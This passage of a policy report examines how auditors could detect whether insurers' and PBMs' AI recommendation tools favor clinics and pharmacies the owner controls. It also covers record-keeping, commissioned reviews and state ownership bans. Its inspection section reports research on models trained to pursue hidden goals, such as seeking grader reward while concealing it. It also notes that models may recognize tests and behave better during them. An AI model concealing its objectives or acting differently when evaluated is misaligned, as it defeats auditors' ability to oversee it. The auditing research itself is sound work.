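These experiments test sponsorship, and common ownership could have a stronger or weaker effect on a model. A prompt that mentions "sponsoring airlines" signals a conflict of interest, which may lead some models to resist. "Our pharmacy" sounds like an ordinary fact about the company, so a model might treat recommending it as good service. But a model that knew the insurer owned the pharmacy might disclose that more readily than it would disclose a commission.

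*Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of ownership by examining whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favor their own makers when users ask which AI system to use. But a model might favor its maker's products only because it learned more about them than about rivals' products.

Another limitation is that the flight study used models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, which their makers have since replaced. The tests of newer models cover invented products and matters of opinion, and the insulin request is the closest any of these experiments comes to health care. A more relevant test would give a current model an insurer's actual system prompt and search tool, and have it advise a patient choosing between a clinic the insurer owns and one it doesn't. The test would vary price, waiting time and ownership separately, and record the model's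 questions and disclosures as well as its recommendation.

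## Finding the objective from the outside: tests an auditor can run

An auditor who can change price, waiting time and ownership separately doesn't have to rely on the company's account of what its system is for. The changes that alter the system's decisions are evidence of whose gains count in those decisions. Five tests use this idea or a similar one. Most need data that only the company holds, so an auditor may need a regulator or court to demand it.

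| Test | What the auditor does | What the auditor needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership swap | Changes only who owns an option and reruns the case | A working copy of the tool that accepts invented cases |
| Repricing | Replaces internal prices with arm's-length prices and reruns the model | The tool, the internal prices, and outside prices for the same services |
| Implicit weights | Estimates how choices respond to each party's gain | Thousands of decisions, every option considered, and the owner's margin on each |
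| Acquisition comparison | Compares decisions before and after a purchase with those at similar sites | Records from both groups for a year or more on each side of the purchase |
| Inspection | Examines the model's inputs, training and internal workings | The model's files and, ideally, its training data |

### Swapping the owner

Suppose an insurer's tool recommends clinics to patients who need a scan. The auditor runs each case twice. In one run, the record lists the insurer's parent as the owner of a particular clinic, and in the other it lists an unrelated company. The price, wait and quality scores stay the same. Here are invented results for 1,000 cases.

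| | Unrelated owner: tool picks the clinic | Unrelated owner: tool picks another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent owns it: tool picks the clinic | 400 | 70 |
| Parent owns it: tool picks another | 30 | 500 |

The decision changed in 100 cases, 70 toward the owned clinic and 30 away from it. If ownership had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's statistic measures how far the split is from even:

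(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 1,600 / 100 = 16

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a value of 16 or more less than one time in 10,000. So ownership almost certainly affects this tool. The statistic measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, which here is a rise from 43 to 47 percent in the clinic's share of recommendations. With 100 times as many cases, an effect a tenth as large would give the same value of 16.

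*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) applies the same statistic to software that predicts reoffending. When few decisions change, the result can depend on which version of the test is used. If seven decisions moved toward the owned clinic and one moved away, the traditional exact test would put the chance of a split at least that uneven at 7.0 percent, while a variant called the mid-p test would put it at 3.9 percent. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013), Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake favor the mid-p test because the exact one is too cautious.

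Software built on a language model may also give different answers to the same case. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 16 invented patients and ran each one ten times. Its decisions differed in 8.7 percent of the pairs of runs. The rate varied by decision, from 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9 percent for advising caution with a controlled drug. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. At 8.7 percent, 87 of the 1,000 decisions in the example would have changed without any swap, so reporting that ownership changed 10 percent of them would be badly wrong. The evidence for an ownership effect is the uneven split in the direction of the changes, because random changes should go both ways equally.

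Conversely, ownership can matter even when swapping the owner changes few more decisions than rerunning the same version. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected share of decisions changed by the swap is the average rerun disagreement rate of the two versions plus the square of the effect. Suppose a tool picks the owned clinic 50 percent of the time under an unrelated owner and 60 percent of the time under the parent. Two runs of the same version would disagree 49 percent of the time on average, and the swap would raise that only to 50 percent. But in 1,000 cases, about 300 decisions would move toward the owned clinic and 200 away from it, for a McNemar statistic of 20.

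Effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If software sorted drugs between pharmacies by profit, as the PBMs in the FTC's documents discussed doing, the swap might move 35 decisions on high-margin drugs toward the owned pharmacy and 35 decisions on low-margin drugs away from it, and the statistic would be zero. An auditor should therefore test high-margin and low-margin drugs separately, and define the two groups before seeing the results.

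To test whether a clinic's ownership affects a model's answers, it is better to keep the clinic's name and change a statement about who owns it. Replacing "Optum" with an invented name could measure only how familiar the name is. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave language models lists of ten products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones, and the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. After changing the ownership statement, the auditor can change an irrelevant detail, such as the landlord, as a control.

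The swap can also miss features that come with ownership. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) discusses the tension between changing one attribute alone and also changing what normally accompanies it. If the tool rewards shared medical records and only the parent's clinics share them, changing the stated owner may not affect the tool's decisions. The auditor can run a second version that also removes the shared records. If only that version changes the decisions, the auditor has to judge whether the tool gives shared records more weight than their benefit to patients justifies.

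### Replacing internal prices

The ownership-swap test would miss a low internal price that the parent set to attract referrals, like the owned clinic's $90 in the section on transfer prices. The second test replaces every internal price with an arm's-length one and reruns the model.

Suppose unrelated insurers pay the owned clinic $110 for the same visit, and an independent clinic charges $100. A model that minimizes the insurer's bill picks the owned clinic at the parent's price of $90, but picks the independent one when the auditor enters $110 instead. The recommendation therefore depended on a price the parent chose. Arm's-length prices are often uncertain, so the auditor should try a range and report where the decision changes. In this example it changes at $100, so the finding holds for any arm's-length price above that.

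A model trained on claims to predict patients' future costs already reflects the parent's prices, so changing the prices only at the moment of decision isn't enough. The auditor would have to reprice the claims and retrain the model by the same method, much as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they changed only the training label.

If nothing changes after the repricing, the model may not respond to small price differences. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store and had AI agents choose among identical products, one of which was 1 percent cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one more than 63 percent of the time, and GPT-4o more than 25 percent. Newer models did better. An auditor can check for this by changing the independent clinic's price by the same amount.

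A positive result can also mislead. For colonoscopies, UnitedHealthcare pays Optum's surgery centers less than outside ones. If the auditor replaced that price with the much higher price rival insurers pay Optum, a cost-minimizing model would switch to an outside center. Yet at UnitedHealthcare's actual average prices, a patient who pays 20 percent of the bill would owe $338 at Optum's center and $524 at the outside one. The test shows that the internal price determines the choice, but the auditor still has to find out who benefits from the discount.

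Researchers don't seem to have published a test of this kind on an insurer's model, so it is unclear how often the result would depend on the choice of benchmark.

### Estimating the weights

The third test estimates how much one party's gain counts against another's. The auditor collects many choices between an owned clinic and an independent one and fits a formula to them, as Wu and colleagues did with flights. An invented result might be:

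log-odds of choosing the owned clinic = a + 0.010 × M − 0.020 × C + 0.060 × Q

M is the extra margin, in dollars, that the owner earns if the patient goes to the owned clinic. C is the extra cost to the patient, and Q is the difference in quality on a 100-point scale. The constant a is any remaining tendency to choose the owned clinic when the two are otherwise equal.

The ratio of the first two coefficients is 0.010 / 0.020 = 0.5, so a dollar for the owner offsets 50 cents of cost to the patient. By the same method, a point of quality offsets $3 of cost to the patient. Suppose a is zero, and the owned clinic earns the owner $200 more, costs the patient $40 more and scores 10 points lower. The log-odds are 2.0 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.6, so the system picks the owned clinic 65 percent of the time. If the owner's margin had no weight, the system would pick it 20 percent of the time.

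If a were 0.6, ownership alone would offset another $30 of the patient's cost, whatever the owner earned. An auditor should report both a and the coefficient on M, because models in the flight experiments favored the sponsor but barely responded to the commission. Both should be zero for a tool that owes the patient loyalty.

Allouah and colleagues used this method on AI shopping agents. They randomly varied prices, ratings, positions and badges across 500 pages in each of eight product categories. The table shows how much more a product could cost after each change without losing sales.

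| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move from the second row to the first | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Raise the average rating by 0.1 | about 33% | 67% | about 25% |
| Double the number of reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

These models have since been replaced by their makers, so the method is now more useful than the figures. The badge result shows a risk in auditing insurers. If an insurer marks its parent's clinics as "preferred" and the auditor counts the mark as a sign of quality, the formula could show no effect of ownership even though the mark is steering patients to those clinics. To avoid this error, the auditor needs to know how a clinic earns the mark.

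### When several objectives fit the same choices

Because Allouah and colleagues varied the features at random, they could separate the effects. In a company's own records, the parties' gains often move together. Suppose the owner always earns 20 percent of the price P that an employer pays. One system adds 0.010 to an option's score for each dollar of the owner's margin and subtracts 0.005 for each dollar of the employer's cost:

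0.010 × 0.2P − 0.005 × P = −0.003P

A second system gives the owner no weight and subtracts 0.003 for each dollar of the employer's cost. The two systems score every option identically, although the first gives a dollar for the owner twice the weight of a dollar for the employer.

Collecting more of the same records wouldn't help the auditor identify the AI's objective. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an objective from behavior: several objectives can fit equally well even with unlimited data. The auditor needs cases in which the candidate objectives lead to different choices. One way to create them is to change the owner's margin while keeping the employer's price fixed.

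An auditor with only records can look for natural differences of this kind. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work in which data from several environments reduced the ambiguity. Insured and self-funded plans could serve as two environments, because refusing a drug like the one traced at the start saves the owner money only in the insured plan. If similar patients get more refusals in insured plans, that is evidence that the AI gives weight to the insurer's savings. The auditor would have to compare plans with the same coverage rules, because employers can choose different ones.

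Any such inference also depends on an assumption about how objectives lead to choices. The formula above assumes smooth tradeoffs. If the system instead has a fixed rule, such as never suggesting a clinic more than 30 miles away, fitting the formula may attribute the rule's effect to cost or margin. Skalse and Abate describe evidence that wrong assumptions of this kind can cause large errors in the inferred objective.

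A mistake about the available options can be just as serious. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a robot that watches a person buy expensive peanuts in flashy packaging. The person never noticed the cheaper pack, but the robot concludes that the person likes flashy packaging and high prices. In the paper's simulations, a wrong list of options usually didn't harm the robot's later decisions, but in the worst cases the robot learned the opposite of the truth. An auditor could make the same mistake with a model that picks a $150 clinic when a $100 one is nearby. The model may give cost little weight, or an earlier step may have dropped the cheaper clinic from its list.

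### Before and after an acquisition

The fourth test can be used when a company actually buys a clinic. It compares the clinic's decisions before and after the purchase with decisions at similar clinics that the company didn't buy. In this invented example, an insurer's parent buys some medical practices, and the figures are the share of surgery patients that the practices send to the parent's surgery centers.

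| Practices | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bought by the parent | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Similar, not bought | 38% | 46% | +8 points |

The extra change at the purchased practices is 7 percentage points. This test doesn't need access to any software, and it includes the effects of staff targets and contracts. For the same reason, it can't show by itself that a model caused the change.

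The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed equally without the purchase. The auditor can check whether they were already moving apart beforehand, as prices were at some practices that Optum bought. The comparison practices may also react to the purchase. If they sent 46 percent of their patients to the surgery centers, but would have sent 50 percent had the centers not become a competitor's, the true effect would be 3 points, not 7. The number of practices matters more than the number of patients, because patients at one practice share the same doctors and managers.

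Comparing dates can help an auditor isolate the software's effect. If the purchased practices get the parent's referral tool six months after the purchase and referrals shift only then, the tool is a more likely cause than the change of owner alone.

The planned CVS split could let an auditor run this test in reverse, because Caremark and the drugstores will have different owners but may keep some of the same software. If Caremark then suggests CVS drugstores less often for similar patients, that would be evidence that shared ownership had affected its suggestions. The auditor would need to start collecting records before the split. A long-term contract between the two companies could preserve the old incentive, though, so an unchanged rate wouldn't prove that ownership had never mattered.

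### Looking inside the model

The fifth test is to examine the model itself. For a simple predictive model, an auditor can read the list of inputs and check what quantity the model was trained to predict. The inputs might include a field for the owner, or one that only owned clinics have. The predicted quantity, or training label, matters as much as the inputs, because Optum's tool disadvantaged Black patients through its label without using race as an input.

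Nothing inside a large language model is labeled to show whose objective it pursues. To test whether auditors can still uncover a model's objective, researchers train a model to have a particular one and ask auditors to find it. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded it in training, and to conceal that goal. Three of four human teams discovered the goal, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

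Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI investigator. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the investigator succeeded 13 percent of the time working alone and 42 percent when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. The single investigator tended to fixate on its first idea. Tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to success. The researchers used this challenge while developing the investigator, so its success rate may be lower elsewhere.

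*AuditBench* is a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviors and are trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its planted behavior, and succeeds if any guess is right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
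| Chat, plus summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Trying to make the models honest backfired because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent for the models that were hardest to audit.

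One model had a planted behavior that resembles a conflict of interest. It gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally, much as an insurer's assistant might favor the owner's clinics only for certain members. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, but when a tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

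Success rates like these make a clean inspection fairly weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose an auditor starts with a 30 percent suspicion that a model has one, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the suspicion to 15 percent if inspection catches 58 percent of such objectives, and only to 25 percent if it catches 22 percent. The investigator in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than today's best models, so auditors may now do better. Every model in the benchmark had something to find, so these success rates don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find.

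### Testing the whole process

Two steps that each look fair can still produce a biased result together. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) proves that the combined unfairness can be arbitrarily large and that simple audits can miss it.

Suppose a clinic the firm owns and an independent clinic are both five miles from a patient. One program makes a short list of clinics, and a second picks the nearest clinic on the list. The first program puts each of the two clinics on half of the lists, but it always pairs the owned clinic with one eight miles away and the independent clinic with one two miles away. As a result, the second program picks the owned clinic every time it is listed and never picks the independent one. Each step seems neutral on its own, so to catch this the auditor has to follow the patient's request through to the final referral.

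Staff can create a similar bias. Suppose the software suggests the owned clinic and the independent clinic 500 times each. Staff with a referral bonus accept 90 percent of the suggestions for the owned clinic and 60 percent of those for the independent one, and send each remaining patient to the clinic the software didn't suggest. The owned clinic ends up with 450 + 200 = 650 patients and the independent clinic with 350. An ownership-swap test on the software alone would show no bias, so the auditor also needs the log of what staff did and the targets their managers set.

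Auditors should test a chatbot through the app that members see. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) compared shopping advice from consumer chatbots with answers obtained through developer interfaces. The websites behind the two sets of answers overlapped by an average of only 12.0 percent for ChatGPT and 14.8 percent for Gemini. Repeating a request also often changed the recommended products.

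One reason for such differences may be what the model is told about itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that three models associated positive words more with their own names than with their competitors' names. GPT-4o gave a different result through the developer interface, and the researchers' first explanation was that it might not have been able to identify itself. An insurer's assistant could similarly look neutral if an auditor tested it without the system prompt that identifies the insurer.

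*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that capable models can also recognize some tests and behave better during them, so a lack of observed failures isn't strong evidence of good behavior. More realistic tests should help. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor the system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. A score for how closely its test conversations resembled real ones rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The models' cheating rate didn't change significantly, so the artificial tests hadn't obviously hidden bad behavior in that case.

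### When the system changes

A system that passes an audit one month may fail it the next. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, though the store and products were the same. An insurer can cause a similar change without changing the model, by editing a system prompt, adding a rule to the option list, or giving call-center staff a new target.

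The auditor should therefore record, with each result, which versions of the model, the prompt, the list-making rules and the staff targets were tested. After any of them changes, the auditor can rerun a fixed set of cases, but the set has to be large enough to detect a bias. If the tool in the first example kept the same bias and the auditor reran only 200 cases, 14 would probably change toward the owned clinic and 6 away. McNemar's statistic would be 3.2, below the usual threshold, and the tool would appear to pass. The auditor should also keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, because a company that knows them all can adjust its system to pass without changing how it treats patients.

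## Audit access, internal barriers or separation

Most of those tests depend on records that the company may not keep or may refuse to share, and finding a bias doesn't remove it. Regulators can demand access to the records, require barriers between divisions, or make the company sell some of its businesses. Congress and the FTC both used a fourth approach in 2026, which changes how PBMs earn money but not who owns them.

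These remedies act on different parts of the weighted sum that defines a revealed objective. The owner's influence on a decision is the owner's gain from it, g, times the weight the system gives that gain, w. An audit estimates w, and internal barriers are meant to keep w at zero. Separation and changes in pay reduce g, and when g is zero, w has no effect. The table applies the remedies to four problems from earlier sections.

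| Problem | Audit access | Internal barriers | Separation | Flat fees for PBMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A referral tool favors the owner's pharmacy because of its profit | Can detect it | Can prevent it if the model never learns the profit | Removes the motive | Little effect |
| A PBM prefers expensive insulin because of the rebate | Can detect it | Little effect, because the PBM itself earns the rebate | Little effect | Removes the motive |
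| An insurer's model refuses needed care to save money | Can detect it | May help if claims staff work apart from finance staff | Little effect | No effect |
| A training label understates some patients' needs | Can detect it | No effect | No effect | No effect |

### The records a model should leave

If an insurer's model suggests where members should go for a scan, an outsider would need seven kinds of record to work out whose interests shaped a suggestion.

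| Record | What it contains | What it could expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named principals | The parties the model acts for | A "member assistant" that also works for the parent's pharmacy |
| Written objective | The quantity the model predicts or maximizes, and who approved it | Spending used in place of medical need |
| Source of every cost field | Whether each price is a paid claim, an internal cost or an outside quote | A transfer price that makes an owned clinic look cheap |
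| Options considered | Every clinic on the list, and the rules that removed others | A cheaper clinic that never reached the ranking step |
| Overrides | Which suggestions staff rejected, and why | Staff who reject only outside clinics |
| Staff targets | Bonuses and discipline tied to the model's output | A forecast that managers enforce as a deadline |
| Version history | Dates of changes to the model, prompt and rules | A change that favors the owner soon after an audit |

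The company should probably hold the full records, because they contain patients' medical details. To stop it from editing them later, a regulator could require a daily digital fingerprint of the records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. The regulator and its auditors should be able to read everything. An employer should see the records for its own plan, including internal prices, and a patient should see the options and reasons in their own case. Publishing all the prices would be riskier, because competing clinics could use them to raise their own prices.

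Some companies already keep records of this kind. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained a UnitedHealthcare committee's minutes on the authorization model that increased denials in early tests. The UnitedHealthcare committee tentatively approved the model a month after discussing those tests. An auditor with access to the underlying cases could have physicians recheck a sample of the added denials to test the company's claim that reviewers had previously missed evidence.

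The main weakness of record-keeping is that a company can meet the requirements without revealing what its tool actually optimizes. A team that expects outsiders to read its written objective may write "best value for members" and let the training data set the weights. Records of the options considered, the cost sources and the overrides are harder to fake, because an auditor can check them against claims and referrals. They are also the most expensive to keep, since a tool that compares 20 clinics has to store 20 sets of prices and scores for each suggestion.

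### Reviews that UnitedHealth commissioned

In June 2025, UnitedHealth's chief executive, Stephen Hemsley, promised outside reviews of the company. UnitedHealth hired two consulting firms, FTI Consulting and Analysis Group, to examine how it assesses the health of Medicare Advantage members, how it reviews requests for care, and how Optum Rx handles drug manufacturers' discounts. UnitedHealth published the results that December and adopted 23 action plans in response, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealth releases companywide policy audit report*.

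The consultants started these reviews in July and finished in November, while the families suing over nH Predict waited more than two years for the main ruling on which documents they could see. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Flags Compliance Gaps in Outside Consultant Reviews* (2025) reports that the consultants called UnitedHealth's policies "robust" but pointed to continuing problems.

According to Healthcare Dive, the reviews found no conclusive evidence that UnitedHealth uses its control of the industry to inflate profits. This is weak evidence that it doesn't, because the three areas reviewed didn't include what UnitedHealthcare pays Optum's clinics or whether it steers patients to them. The review of drug discounts came closest to examining a conflict of interest, since a PBM can gain by keeping money that its clients expect to receive. FTI also said it hadn't evaluated legal compliance,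 according to Amina Niasse of Reuters.

In July 2026 UnitedHealth published FTI's review of HouseCalls, its home-visit program for members. UnitedHealth Group's *Risk Assessment Report and Context* reports that FTI took a random sample of 200 visits from 2025, which had produced 494 diagnoses that count toward Medicare payments. The visit records supported 96.6 percent of the diagnoses. UnitedHealth then looked for other evidence for the remaining 17, and FTI accepted 12 of them, which raised the supported share to 99 percent.

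The company compares the initial 3.4 percent of unsupported diagnoses with a 5 percent threshold that Medicare uses in related audits. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 5.5 percent. A larger problem is that FTI tested only whether the diagnoses were accurate. Even if every diagnosis were correct, the program could still put the owner's income ahead of the patient's time if the visits concentrated on finding conditions that raise Medicare's payments.

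UnitedHealth Group's *Our Commitment to Strong Performance and Progress* (2026) announced the latest review in November. The review found that UnitedHealthcare has an "industry-leading approach" to writing medical policies. Those policies set the criteria for coverage, so the review doesn't show how staff or software apply them.

UnitedHealth chose the reviewers and the subjects of all these reviews. The Senate staff, by contrast, based their 2024 report on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that new inspector general reports cast doubt on the company's claims that it was cutting back on prior authorization, the requirement to get approval before treatment.

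A company can also end an audit that it controls. Two shareholder groups allege that UnitedHealth ended an internal audit of Medicare billing (Hughes, 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*). No court has ruled on the allegation.

### Examiners the company doesn't choose

State insurance regulators are developing their own way to examine insurers' AI through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Twelve states began a pilot on March 2, 2026 that was due to run through September, according to Fenwick (2026). The pilot uses a structured set of questions that the NAIC first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in August. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, regulators can use the supplement when they examine insurers, but it isn't a law,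 a rating or a certificate. Under the timetable in Coverager (2026), a new version was to go out for comment in September and possibly come up for adoption in November.

These examiners work for the state, so they are more independent than consultants the insurer hires. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises insurers to treat a pilot request as an early examination that could affect what regulators look at later.

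NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) describes its purpose as understanding how insurers use AI and whether their governance can manage the risks. It doesn't explicitly cover ownership conflicts, so an insurer with a capable oversight committee and a complete list of its models could pass even if one of those models favored its parent's clinics. Regulators could fix much of this by asking whether any recommendation changes an affiliate's income, and by how much. They might still need separate authority to get the affiliate's records, and self-funded employer plans are largely outside state insurance regulation.

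European platform law uses both auditors chosen by the company and auditors appointed by the regulator. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The platform picks the auditor, but the auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform related consulting in the previous year. These audits cover duties such as assessing risks to users and explaining recommendations. A separate law, the Digital Markets Act, bans self-preferencing and lets the European Commission demand access to data and algorithms and appoint its own auditors. A regulator examining ownership conflicts at an insurer would do better to copy the Digital Markets Act, because the insurer wouldn't control who did the audit or what it covered.

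Outsiders can learn something without official access. Dash and colleagues describe several methods, including programs that impersonate users and volunteers who act as testers. An insurer's members could share the clinics and pharmacies its app suggested. That might reveal a pattern, but it wouldn't show the owner's margin or the options the app left out. Dash and colleagues also warn that there may be no neutral design to compare a platform with, which is a problem for any auditor, whatever their access.

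### Barriers between divisions

An internal barrier stops one division from using another's data or serving its interests. An insurer might keep its referral staff from seeing clinics' profits, give each division its own model, and ban bonuses for sending patients to a sister company. Such barriers let the group keep its shared warehouses, software and buying power while removing the most direct ways to favor its own businesses.

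A shared model can defeat such a barrier even if every employee obeys it. Suppose a parent company trains one model to predict group profit, using all its divisions' records, and gives each division a copy. A visit to an owned clinic earns the group $60 more than a visit to an independent one, so the model learns to score the owned clinic higher whenever the clinic's name or address appears in the input. Referral staff never see the $60, but it affects where they send patients. Deleting the profit field from the referral tool would not fix this, because the model has already learned from it.

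Shared training data can also expose outside customers' secrets. Optum Insight checks claims for health plans that may compete with UnitedHealthcare. If a company in that position trained a shared model on a rival's claims, its own insurer could use the model to estimate the rival's costs without opening the rival's files, then underbid the rival for an employer's business. An auditor could compare the shared model with one trained without those files. If the shared model's estimates of the rival's costs were off by $15 per member and the other model's by $40, the rival's information would probably have leaked.

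A firm could start each division's model from a general model that has seen no division's private records, then train each copy only on data that an independent company could have had. This would also block the nurse-call program described earlier, which needed both the clinic's records and the insurer's claims. A more selective barrier would let divisions share medical facts but not profit data. The model could value an avoided readmission at Medicare's price instead of an internal one.

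Medical and financial information are hard to separate in Medicare Advantage because a new diagnosis often raises the insurer's income. The firm would need a rule about what each model may use a diagnosis for, and an auditor to check that the firm follows it.

Separate pay can also hurt customers and the group, because managers whose bonuses depend only on their own division's profit may each add a markup, as the factory manager did in the section on transfer prices. Top executives usually own the parent's stock anyway, so they still gain when a model favors the group, and they may decide which version of the model to keep.

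A stronger barrier would take some decisions away from the group. In *Ban Prior Authorization*, a brief for the advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, Garden-Monheit and Freer (2026) propose banning companies with a financial conflict from both requiring approval and deciding the requests. They would allow prior authorization only in narrow cases without a conflict, and never allow AI to issue denials. They point out that other groups besides UnitedHealth have bought contractors that decide these requests. Cigna, for example, bought EviCore in 2018.

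Their proposal would remove a motive for wrongful denials, but insurers have that motive even without common ownership, and an independent contractor may deny requests to keep the insurer's business. So selling naviHealth would help much less than having someone without a stake in the savings choose and pay the reviewer. But such a reviewer would have less reason to refuse wasteful care, and members could pay for it through higher premiums.

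### State bans on owning both a PBM and a pharmacy

In 2025 Arkansas became the first state to ban PBMs from owning pharmacies. According to White & Case's *Arkansas Bans PBMs from Owning Pharmacies*, the law, Act 624, was to take effect on January 1, 2026 and let the state pharmacy board revoke licenses, with some exceptions to preserve patients' access.

Judge Brian Miller of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas blocked Act 624 in July 2025. In *Express Scripts, Inc. v. Richmond*, he found that it probably violated the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which limits states' power to discriminate against businesses from other states. The act's text referred to "business tactics that have driven locally-operated pharmacies out of business", which suggested that legislators wanted to protect local companies. Miller also thought the act conflicted with TRICARE, the military's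 health program. He rejected most of the companies' other arguments, including that the act took their property without compensation.

Miller considered the ban excessive partly because Arkansas already regulated PBMs' conduct. PBMs had to pay pharmacies at least what a drug cost, pay outside pharmacies no less than their own, and accept any pharmacy that agreed to a plan's terms. He believed these rules were enough to control the conflict of interest.

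That reasoning is weaker if other courts strike down the conduct rules. On April 7, 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that ERISA, the federal law on employer health plans, overrides similar Tennessee rules that made PBMs accept any willing pharmacy and stopped them from paying patients to use particular ones (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Rejects Tennessee Law on Pharmacy Benefit Managers*, 2026). In June, the Eighth Circuit, which covers Arkansas, struck down that state's rules on how close members must live to a network pharmacy. Its judges also seemed skeptical of an Iowa law in September, according to Law360's *8th Circ. Questions Iowa's Bid To Unblock Parts Of PBM Law*.

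ERISA can defeat even a mild rule about how a PBM runs an employer's plan, but Miller thought it probably didn't prevent Arkansas from deciding who may hold a pharmacy license. An ownership ban could therefore be easier to defend than a conduct rule if legislators wrote it without favoring local businesses. Arkansas's appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to Mintz's *State Regulation of PBMs Subject to Robust Legal Challenges* (2026).

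Tennessee tried to write such a law. Its FAIR Rx Act, signed on May 22, 2026, bars companies that own a PBM or insurer from holding more than 5 percent of a pharmacy in the state, according to Healthcare Brew's *How Tennessee's PBM law could affect retail pharmacies at large*. The act exempts military and other federal contracts, omits language about protecting local pharmacies, and takes effect on July 1, 2028. Caremark, Express Scripts and the PBMs' trade group have each sued to stop it. Mintz, a law firm that represents health plans, expects bans like this to fail in court.

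### What separation would change

The 5 percent limit shows how separation changes a model's incentives. In the earlier example of the two pharmacies, sending a patient to the owned one earned the owner $690 and cost the employer and patient $500. A system that ignored the rival's profit would choose the owned pharmacy if it valued a dollar for the owner at more than 72 percent of a dollar for the employer or patient. With a 5 percent stake, the owner would gain only $34.50, so the system would have to value the owner's dollar more than 14 times as much as theirs. Few companies would find it worthwhile to favor the owner that heavily, so no one would have to inspect the software.

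A contract could bring the motive back if the pharmacy paid the PBM for each referral. But a payment between two companies would leave a record, like the one that led prosecutors to Practice Fusion. Partial ownership is another way around a ban. Dash and colleagues report that when India stopped Amazon from selling directly to shoppers on its own site, Amazon formed joint ventures with other retailers, and two of those ventures came to rank among the site's biggest sellers. Tennessee's limit would prevent a large stake of that kind.

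The companies' strongest objection is that bans would close pharmacies. The trade group's complaint, PCMA (2026), argues that independent pharmacies turned to legislators instead of competing on price and service. It says CVS operates 134 retail and two specialty pharmacies in Tennessee. CVS said it would close them all rather than sell Caremark, NewsChannel 5 reported. It puts the number of patients at 1.5 million, or about 11,000 per store if they all used the stores. Other pharmacies would struggle to absorb that many at once.

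CVS's plan to split has since weakened this argument. If the split goes ahead on schedule, the drugstores and Caremark will have different owners before Tennessee's law takes effect, so the drugstores could stay open. The law would still affect specialty pharmacy, which CVS plans to keep with Caremark and where the FTC found some of the largest markups.

The companies also argue that integration lowers costs. That may be true of shared warehouses and mail delivery, but the evidence on prices gives reason for doubt. According to News From The States, a state audit found that all of Tennessee's PBMs paid their affiliated pharmacies more than others, in some cases up to 160 times as much. That extreme is weak evidence of the typical difference, but to justify the higher payments, the companies would still have to show that they save plans money elsewhere.

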